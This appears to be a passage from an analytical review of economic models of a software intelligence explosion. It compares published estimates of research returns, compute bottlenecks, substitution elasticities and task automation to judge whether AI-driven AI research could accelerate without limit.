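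### How fast the human share has to shrink

In their paper on automation thresholds, Davidson and colleagues reply to the weak-link argument. They argue that growth can still explode if the share of automated tasks increases fast enough, because the limit set by human tasks then keeps rising.

The software model shows how fast is fast enough. Suppose that every 1% improvement in software reduces the share of tasks that need people by μ percent. The formula for R_max implies that research effort can then rise by μ/(1−σ) percent. That much extra effort eventually improves software by a further r × μ/(1−σ) percent. The loop gain is above 1 if

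μ > (1−σ) / r

Even complete automation does not produce an explosion unless the return is above 1. With r = 1.2 and σ = 0.3, μ has to be above 0.58, so each doubling of software efficiency must remove at least a third of the tasks that people still do. If σ is 0.5, it must remove about a quarter. Tadepalli also uses a separate parameter for how fast tasks are automated.

For AI labor to keep its value as it becomes abundant, the human share has to fall by 1−σ percent for every 1% increase in AI labor per person. At σ = 0.3, it must drop by 38% each time AI labor per person doubles. Starting from 10%, it would be 6.2% after one doubling and below 0.1% after ten.

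If AI labor doubled every year, the human share would have to shrink by 38% a year, much faster than the historical rates Jones and Tonetti find, which are about 2% for private business and 4% for computers. Those rates cover whole industries, including factory work, and come from machines that each did one kind of job. AI research is mostly computer work, and one new model can take over many of its tasks at once, so the research could be automated faster.

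The reply assumes that every task will eventually be automated. If 1% of tasks always needed people, the limit would be 720 times the human-only level when σ is 0.3, however quickly the other 99% were automated. The reply also assumes that automation does not slow down as it reaches the hardest tasks, although people will presumably automate the easy ones first. Finally, it assumes that researchers whose tasks are automated can help with those that remain. A specialist in low-level chip code may not be much use at choosing research directions.

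### Why AI researchers need chips for experiments

Even if AI could do everything that human researchers do, it would still need to test its ideas. Testing a better way to train language models usually requires training a model, which uses chips that cannot run AI researchers at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues list this experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labor, the computing that runs AI researchers, and the computing that trains new models. Tadepalli omits experimental compute from his model and leaves modeling all the roles of computing to future research.

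Experimental compute can limit research even when the automated share is 100%. Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on researchers and experimental compute, then gets unlimited researchers but no more compute. The formula for s applies again, with s equal to one half. Research effort can rise to at most 1.35 times its original level if σ is 0.3, 2 times if σ is 0.5, and 8 times if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

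Compute differs from human labor because companies can buy more of it. A shortage of experimental compute therefore stops the software loop without necessarily stopping the larger loop that includes investment in chips. If experimental compute grew at the rate n and nothing could substitute for it, software efficiency would grow at r × n in the long run, the same formula that applies to human researchers when their number grows at the rate n.

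### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ between researchers and experimental compute using data on DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. The main estimates use 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

The method uses prices to estimate σ. If wages rise relative to the cost of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing will buy much more computing per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will barely change the ratio. σ is the percentage change in that ratio for each 1% change in relative prices. Whitfill and Wu took wages from company accounts, job postings and salary websites, computing prices from cloud rental rates, and employee numbers from a commercial database.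 They assumed that AI did no research before 2025.

In their first version, the quantity of computing is what matters, and σ is 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests the two are substitutes.

In the second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model. The number of such experiments is research compute divided by the compute used to train the leading model. Models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional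 experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also work out what each value implies for an explosion when compute is fixed. In their equation, γ is the weight of experimental compute when σ is 1.

| σ between researchers and experimental compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ) r > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The top row is the original threshold, so the first estimate does not change the condition for the software loop. In the middle row, giving experiments a weight of one half raises the required return from 1 to 2. The bottom row requires each discovery to make the next proportional gain easier. If that were so, a constant number of human researchers would already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The second estimate therefore nearly rules out a software-only explosion.

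They repeated the estimates with different samples and methods.

| Version of the data | σ with computing | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

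One value in the computing column is below 1. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, that changes an explosion from possible to very unlikely, although they describe all the results as qualitatively similar.

The data for the second version have a more serious problem. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the regression can only measure how employee numbers changed with prices and model size. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

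Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year, 2024, implies a very different split, with about 90% of research compute going to experiments and other research and about 10% to the final training runs of released models. The two figures may count different things as training. A wrong ratio between the two uses would not by itself bias σ, because a constant multiple drops out of the calculation. The estimates would be wrong if the ratio had changed over time, and there is little public evidence on that. The 90% figure still shows that experiments are a large use of computing.

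### Improvements that appear only at scale

Whether researchers need large experiments depends partly on whether a good idea looks good in a small test. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Better algorithms had reduced the computing needed to train a model of given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions accounted for that reduction.

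They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, compared with the 21.7-fold gain implied by multiplying the separate gains. Even after they allowed for other inventions from the literature, small-scale gains came to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

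The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with the amount of computing, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to about 77-fold at 2017 training scale and several hundred-fold by 2023. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data also helped more at large scale. In their extrapolation to 2023, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of a 3,360-fold total gain.

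These results support the view that large experiments matter. Someone who tested the transformer only on a tiny model would have found a useful improvement but could have missed most of its value. The results also mean that algorithms and computing did not contribute separately to past progress. Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may have come from older inventions that became more useful as budgets rose. If computing stopped growing, progress from AI researchers could be slower than the historical record suggests, even if their ideas were excellent.

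The 88% figure comes from extending a trend far beyond the data. The models tested had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), whereas leading models in 2023 were thousands of times larger. The tests also looked mainly at pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They provide less evidence about later training or the software that surrounds a finished model, where improvements may require far fewer resources to test.

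### Can better experiments replace bigger ones?

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that additional labor could go into developing better ideas, designing experiments more carefully, and choosing which ones to run. A lab with a million AI researchers could analyze every result thoroughly, check for errors before starting a run, and stop runs that are going badly.

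Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of models of different sizes, all far below frontier size, and saw the transformer's advantage grow with scale. A single small test could have missed this trend.

Whitfill and Wu's second version uses a multiplier to represent extrapolation from small experiments. If experiments at one thousandth of frontier size give reliable results, the same computing power can test a thousand times as many ideas. But a constant multiplier raises research effort only once, so it does not change the condition for an explosion. To restore the feedback, AI researchers would have to get better at extrapolating as software improves. If nothing else can replace experiments and r is 1.2, the same chips would have to yield at least 1.8 times as many useful experiments with each doubling of software efficiency.

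Better training algorithms do not automatically supply those extra experiments. They reduce the computing needed for a test of a given quality, but they also improve the frontier model by the same proportion, so a test at the new frontier takes as large a share of the computing as before. This depends on the second version's assumption that experiments must keep up with the frontier. If an idea only has to work on a model of last year's ability, better algorithms do reduce the computing needed to test it.

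Buying more chips has a similar limitation. If a company always uses additional chips to train a proportionally larger frontier model, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays constant. To run more, it would have to devote a growing share of its computing to research, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

Company records alone are unlikely to settle the value of σ, because wages, computing prices and model sizes all changed together. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials. Such a trial could vary research teams' computing and their human or AI help independently, then compare the teams' progress. If teams with more help gained little unless they also had more computing, σ would be low.

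Such a trial would still have to be short enough to pay for, and could increase labor perhaps tenfold, whereas the software loop involves increases of a thousandfold or more. In the table for 90% automation, ten AI workers per person gave almost the same result at σ = 0.3 as at σ = 1, and the difference became large only with more AI workers. A trial would therefore be most informative if some teams had so much AI labor that computing was clearly scarce.

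## Can more copies stand in for better researchers?

The calculations so far count all research in one unit. They treat an AI researcher as worth one human researcher, or a fixed fraction of one, so enough of them can supply any amount of work on the tasks that AI does. This assumes that enough weak researchers can match one outstanding researcher. The software loop depends on this assumption, because more efficient software mainly allows more copies of an existing model.

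### One unit for every researcher

In the idea production function, research effort R is a single number, which economists calculate by giving each researcher a weight and adding up the weights. If a first-year student has a thousandth of the weight of a leading scientist, 1,000 students supply the same R as the scientist, and 1,001 students supply more. The duplication parameter λ does not change this, because the equation applies λ to the total.

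This does little harm in national statistics, because the mix of talent among researchers changes slowly, but AI could multiply one kind of researcher thousands of times while other kinds stay scarce.

Tadepalli argues that if research adds up in common units, some number of freshman computer science majors would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

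He therefore splits research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do, however many copies there are. Within a task he keeps the common unit, so an AI that does the task very well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. He concedes that his objection still applies within a task, but finds the assumption more palatable there than for research as a whole.

Whether more copies can stand in for better researchers depends on the task. A model that needs three attempts to fix a bug is as good as one that needs a single attempt, if each attempt costs a third as much and mistakes are easy to spot. But a thousand mostly poor suggestions for a research direction are worth little unless someone can recognize the good one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where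 checking is expensive. More copies can probably make up for lower quality on the same kinds of tasks.

Keeping the unit within tasks also gives "capability" an unusual meaning. In Tadepalli's model, it refers only to the share of tasks that AI can do at all, so an AI that writes better code counts as more efficient rather than more capable. Similarly, an AI that chose research directions better than any human would appear as an efficiency gain on one task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment, which other forecasts emphasize.

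### How much AI labor there is, and where it can work

Tadepalli uses the same idea production function, with A now standing for the general level of AI technology. Two quantities depend on A:

efficiency = c × A^η

h = A^(−μ)

Here c is a constant. X, the supply of AI labor measured in human researchers, equals efficiency times a fixed stock of computing. The human share of tasks, h, shrinks as technology improves but never reaches zero. When A rises by 1 percent, X rises by η percent and h falls by μ percent.

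A laboratory that wants the most research from L people and X units of AI labor puts the people on the tasks that AI cannot do. With f = 1 − h for the automated share, its research effort is

R = [f^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + h^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is below 1. The formula stops applying when AI can do so many tasks that its labor would be spread more thinly than people's. Some people then return to automated tasks, and research effort is simply L + X.

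The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the people could do alone, with σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main value.

| AI labor per person | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, raising AI labor from 10 to 1,000 units per person increases research effort by about a third. With only 10 units of AI labor per person, raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% does not increase research effort.

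### Why both returns must be above 1

In this model, the total supply of labor, L + X, and the remaining human tasks each put an upper limit on research effort. The limit from the human tasks, R_max, is proportional to h^(−1/(1−σ)).

A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the labor supply by η percent and R_max by μ/(1−σ) percent. In the long run, research effort grows with the limit that rises more slowly. If m is the smaller of the two percentages, growth keeps accelerating only if λm is larger than β. Both of these conditions must therefore hold:

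efficiency return = λη/β > 1

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

For example, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, each 1% improvement in technology has to raise efficiency by more than 0.83% and reduce the human share of tasks by more than 0.33%.

If the efficiency return alone is above 1, the weak-link problem applies. AI labor becomes abundant, but R_max rises too slowly to offset the difficulty of finding new ideas, so growth slows.

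If only the capability return is above 1, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same chips run the same number of AI researchers, who have to cover all those tasks. Unless efficiency gains enlarge that workforce enough, an AI laboratory has the same problem as an economy with a constant population.

Progress can still speed up for a while when one condition fails. If a laboratory with 1,000 units of AI labor per person raises its automated share from 50% to 99%, its research effort grows from about 6 to about 960 times the human level. After that, only more AI labor can raise research effort much further.

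### From time horizons to a share of tasks

The level of technology, A, has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. Their ratios are easier, because on a balanced growth path the two returns become ratios of growth rates:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which h shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

Measuring how fast h shrinks is hard because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only totals.

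Tadepalli uses the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. He assumes a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The automated share is then the fraction of working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

To calculate that fraction he needs to know how long research tasks are. Above four hours, he assumes that the share of hours in tasks longer than T follows a Pareto curve:

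share of hours in tasks longer than T = constant × T^(−k)

He estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the work that still needs people by about 60% (1 − 2^(−1.31)), whatever the starting horizon.

METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Some of that growth comes from larger training runs, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better software. By this calculation, software improvements alone reduce the human share of AI research by about 69% a year. He measures the growth of research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Putting these figures into the formula gives a capability return of 3.45.

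### What the estimates give

For the efficiency return, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The last column of the table shows the return each estimate would give by itself, which is the estimate divided by the growth in staff.

| What the estimate covers | Weight | Gain per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
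| Training language models | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1/6 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The first estimate is closest to the quantity the growth model uses, because the efficiency of running a finished AI model determines how many AI researchers the chips can supply. It comes from a small set of freely downloadable AI models over about a year and a half. The weighted average return is 1.07, or about 1.26 without the last row. Counting experimental compute as well as staff would make research effort grow faster and lower the return to 0.8.

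To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew all six model inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI gained new tasks fast enough but efficiency improved too slowly. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle. At the main estimate, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

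The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, and it would change if Tadepalli had chosen different ranges to cover the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The data are noisy and come from past rather than current AI development, so he thinks they cannot support a precise probability. Adding experimental compute to the model could make an explosion less likely, and adding superhuman research judgment could make one more likely.

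The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Knowing the other five inputs exactly would remove only 24% of it. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, accounts for only about 2%, which is surprising given the weak-link results. In this model σ affects only the capability return, and that return is usually well above 1. A low σ would matter much more if the model included experimental compute.

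### How long are research tasks?

The capability return depends heavily on k, which is estimated from little data. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks from METR's test suite that skilled people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but only five of those have a measured time.

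The next table shows how much the answer changes with the data and the cutoff. In the last column, the other inputs stay at their main values.

| Data used to fit the curve | Tasks | k | Remaining work removed per doubling of the horizon | Capability return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite, over 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% | 1.37 |
| METR suite, over 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% | 1.92 |
| METR suite, over 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% | 3.45 |
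| Software developers' own tasks, over 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 73% | 4.93 |

k more than doubles between the one-hour and four-hour cutoffs, but it would stay roughly constant if task lengths followed one Pareto curve throughout. The curve may hold only for longer tasks, as Tadepalli assumes. Alternatively, the lack of long tasks in the data may make long work look rarer than it is, which would push k up. The developers in the last row were asked for tasks of at most two hours, so that sample underrepresents long tasks by design. Neither dataset includes research projects that take months.

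Whether a low k brings the capability return below 1 also depends on σ. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the return is 0.77 when k is 0.52 and 1.9 when k is 1.31.

METR's tasks are tests, not a sample of researchers' daily work. They have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. On the fitted curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon could already do about 88% of the work in the suite. It might do a much smaller share of the work in a laboratory, where people often have to decide what the task is.

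Ord adds that a time horizon is much like the average time between mistakes, so a system with an infinite horizon could still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas. If those abilities limit research, the horizon trend overstates how quickly the human share is shrinking.

### Putting a price on quality

Cunningham and colleagues count quality differently. They suppose that AI contributes a number of effective researchers equal to

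N = C × q^θ

where C is the computing that runs AI researchers, q is the capability of the model and θ is how much capability counts relative to numbers. They measure q with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and define it so that one extra point multiplies q by about 2.7. Existing estimates then put θ at about 0.15 to 0.3, so that one point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies.

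Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Under this formula, one copy of the newer model is equivalent to between 11 and about 120 copies of the older one, depending on θ. The formula still allows enough weak researchers to replace a strong one. If there are research problems that no number of copies of the older model could solve, no value of θ is right.

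The exchange rate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues derive θ partly from a 2023 Epoch AI study of how developers can trade training compute against the compute used to run models. Their figures imply that 1% more training compute is worth 1% to 2% more copies. Tadepalli cites the same study as finding that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of 10, which implies only 0.5% to 1% more copies for each 1% of extra training compute.

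Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much one more point of capability has to raise research effort for progress to accelerate without outside help. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, and estimate that 1% more efficiency raises q by 6.5%. On those figures, one more point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, even that gain is only 9% a point.

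Under the formula for N, the 15% is hard to reach. If a company spends a share S of its research budget on running AI researchers, one point raises its research effort by about θ × S. To reach 15%, S would have to be one half if θ is 0.3, and the whole budget if θ is 0.15. There is almost no public data on the share companies actually spend.

A fixed exchange rate between the number of copies and their quality is probably too simple. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The earliest models were no use to researchers, so even a large improvement in them made no difference to research.

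### A labor explosion or an intelligence explosion?

Ord observes that when A measures efficiency, the basic model describes a labor explosion, which produces more and more researchers of the same quality. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably include some of both. Similarly, in Whitfill and Wu's model, explosive progress in algorithms guarantees explosive growth in the number of AI researchers, but it leads to explosive growth in intelligence only if intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute increases.

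Ord thinks the basic model may understate progress, while Tadepalli thinks it overstates how far copies can go. Ord treats the model as a lower bound once AI can do research as well as people, because better minds can only add to what more copies achieve. Tadepalli considers the period before that, when AI cannot do some research tasks and extra copies cannot do them either. The model is no longer a lower bound if experiments or missing abilities hold back the AI researchers.

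According to Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times more copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000. If the rest of the gain went into making each copy more capable, developers would be giving up a further 250-fold increase in the number of copies.

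### Better at research, or better at everything?

A model that becomes much better at AI research need not become better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into the software loop, so the loop can accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. Tadepalli's notion of capability is narrow in this sense, since it counts only AI research tasks.

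Broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep improving it fast enough. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each 1% improvement in software raises the growth rate of software by 0.1%. If the same improvement also reduces the effect of further software gains on broad capability by 0.2%, the growth rate of broad capability falls by 0.1%. Software efficiency still approaches a singularity, but broad capability levels off toward a ceiling.

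Acceleration could stay narrow if work outside AI research needs data that better algorithms cannot replace. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, concentrated in software, mathematics, games and other areas where a computer can check the answer. But they also suggest that a narrow system that was very good at improving algorithms might discover how to make models learn from few examples while in use, which would quickly help with everything else.

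### Ten copies or one researcher ten times faster

An efficiency gain can be used to run more copies of an AI or, within limits, to run each copy faster. In the basic model the two are equivalent, because both raise R. But the duplication that λ measures arises only between researchers who work at the same time. One researcher who works ten times faster does ten years of research in one year, and starts each of those ten years knowing the results of the year before.

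If N researchers all work s times as fast, and everything else in the laboratory speeds up with them, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ s N^λ A^(1−β)

where A is again software efficiency, and λ applies to N but not to s. With λ at 0.6, ten times as many copies make progress four times as fast, while a tenfold increase in speed makes it ten times as fast.

Whether efficiency gains go into more copies or faster ones can decide whether growth explodes. The return is λ/β if every gain goes into copies and 1/β if every gain goes into speed. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, that is 0.8 for copies and 1.33 for speed. If software efficiency initially triples each year, its growth would slow down with copies but reach a singularity after about 3.6 years with speed.

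Dividing the gains between copies and speed gives an intermediate result. With the same λ and β, growth explodes only if at least three eighths of each gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, goes into speed. Greenblatt estimates that speed accounts for about a sixth of the combined increase in copies and speed. Improvements in the quality of each copy could make up the difference, but the model has no term for them.

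Returns estimated from staff numbers already include the penalty for duplicated work, because laboratories grew by hiring more people, not by making them think faster. If λ is 0.6, an estimated return of 1.07 to adding copies corresponds to a return of about 1.8 to making each copy faster.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another, so adding more AI agents does not produce them any sooner. Routine work such as tuning settings can run in parallel, but inventing a new architecture cannot. An AI that thought 100 times faster than a person could still fit a year of such work into a few days. Taken literally, this argument sets λ to zero for novel research, so one researcher would invent new architectures as quickly as a thousand. That seems too strong, since a thousand researchers can at least try different approaches.

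Faster thinking does not make experiments finish sooner. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project thinking and half waiting for training runs. Thinking ten times faster shortens the project by 45%, and thinking infinitely fast shortens it by 50%. A laboratory can use the waiting time to pursue other ideas if it has the chips to test them.

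## What do measured returns to research imply?

The return to research, r, is easier to estimate in advance than the other quantities that determine whether the software loop accelerates, because people have been improving software for decades and recording the results. If r is above 1, AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips would speed up their own progress. Most published estimates for software are above 1, but modest changes in what counts as progress or effort can push them below 1.

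### Dividing one growth rate by another

On a balanced growth path, the return to research is the ratio of two growth rates:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

where g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Nobody needs to know λ or β separately. (Both rates are continuous, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10.)

Research effort has several ingredients, which Cunningham and colleagues combine as

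g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

L is the number of human researchers, E is experimental compute, and K is the computing that runs AI researchers. Each S is that input's share of the research budget. These shares are good weights for the inputs if a laboratory spends its money well. If another dollar of computing helps research more than another dollar of salary, the laboratory gains by moving money into computing until the two are equally useful. At that point, 1% more of an input that takes a third of the budget adds about a third of a percent to research effort.

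Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency, research staff and experimental compute each triple every year. That gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly at the threshold. The two growth rates are rounded numbers that happen to be equal, and other values of both are defensible. The table shows r for several combinations.

| Growth of efficiency per year | Research effort doubles each year | Triples | Quadruples |
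|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.66 |

Each row is based on a published estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. The two lowest come from Gundlach and colleagues' study of how gains depend on scale, and apply to small and frontier-sized models respectively. The 3-fold figure covers only pre-training, while the 3.5-fold and 10-fold figures also include improvements made after it. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, which is consistent with both of the first two columns.

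If research effort triples each year, r is below the threshold when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and above it when efficiency grows 3.5-fold. If efficiency triples each year, r is above the threshold when research effort doubles and below it when research effort quadruples.

### A chess program with good records

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested the division against a more careful method, using data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into 255 observations of efficiency, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of test games and trials that developers ran each day on the project's testing platform.

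They then fitted a version of the idea production function that allows for random variation and sudden jumps, like the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The maximum likelihood estimates are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which give an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is just over one standard error above this estimate.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by its testing growth of 23% a year gives a very different answer, an r of 2.4. This method is valid only on a balanced path, and the fitted values suggest Stockfish was not on one. If r is 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast, so its progress should have been slowing.

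The idea production function shows how large the error is. Taking its growth rate gives

r = g_A / g_R + h / (β g_R)

where h is the rate at which g_A itself is rising. When progress is slowing, h is negative and the simple division overstates r. When progress is speeding up, it understates r. For Stockfish, growth of 55% should have been shrinking by about 17% of itself each year, and including that term brings 2.4 down to 0.83.

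For language models, the correction can instead raise the estimated return. Suppose that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, β is 0.5, and the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 10% a year. The return is then about 1.17, compared with 1 before the correction. Over one year, that rise in the growth rate would take yearly progress from 3-fold to about 3.4-fold, a change too small to detect in the published estimates of efficiency.

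### Estimates from a single data point

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for total progress over a long period. They measured research effort by counting the different authors who published papers on the subject. Because they had so little data, they had to start with a prior distribution for each parameter and update it. The prior for r was wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

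| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r (90% interval) | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |

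All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The SAT solver estimate also has the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the pace of Moore's Law with a statement in another study's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs to learn a game, not how much computing it needs. Laboratories can run more AI researchers on the same chips only if the computing requirement falls.

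Erdil and colleagues also found that good records do not guarantee a convincing estimate. They refitted the US productivity data from which Bloom and colleagues got an r of 0.32. Their best estimate of r was similar, at 0.25, but they could not reject that λ is zero, which would mean research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 66 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove US growth must do so for reasons outside this dataset.

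In AI too, if efficiency and staff both grow smoothly, dividing one growth rate by the other gives a value of r whether or not the staff caused the progress. In the chess data, testing rose and fell enough to show an effect, and a test of λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.004. Even there, developers may have run more tests when the program looked promising, so progress may have partly caused the effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects but did not find one.

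### From vision to language models

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use these estimates to argue that r is probably above 1 for AI software. They give the most weight to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and treat chess, SAT solvers and linear programming as less relevant. All the central estimates except the one for chess are between 1 and 4. For language models they cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as for vision.

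Eth and Davidson also estimate the pace of software progress in language models. Training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The price of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021, although cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for part of the fall. They use a doubling time of 6 months, roughly the midpoint, which is a fourfold gain each year. If research staff triples each year, that implies an r of about 1.26. The estimate would be 0.95 using the 8-month figure and 2.1 using the 3.6-month figure.

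Eth and Davidson think these efficiency figures leave out the most valuable progress. Training a language model to act as a helpful assistant, for example, makes it far more useful without reducing the computing it needs. They count such a gain as a doubling of software if it increases useful thinking as much as doubling efficiency would. By that definition, r is higher than the efficiency data suggest, but nobody has measured by how much.

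In their study of a software explosion for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and treat equal proportional steps as equally likely. This gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1, which they round to a 60% chance that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Using simulations that also vary the initial speed-up and the distance to the physical limits of software, they estimate about a 60% chance that software progress compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses ten years into one.

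The 60% chance of acceleration follows from the endpoints that Davidson and Houlden chose. With a range of 0.3 to 2.7, which has the same width, the chance would be about 45%.

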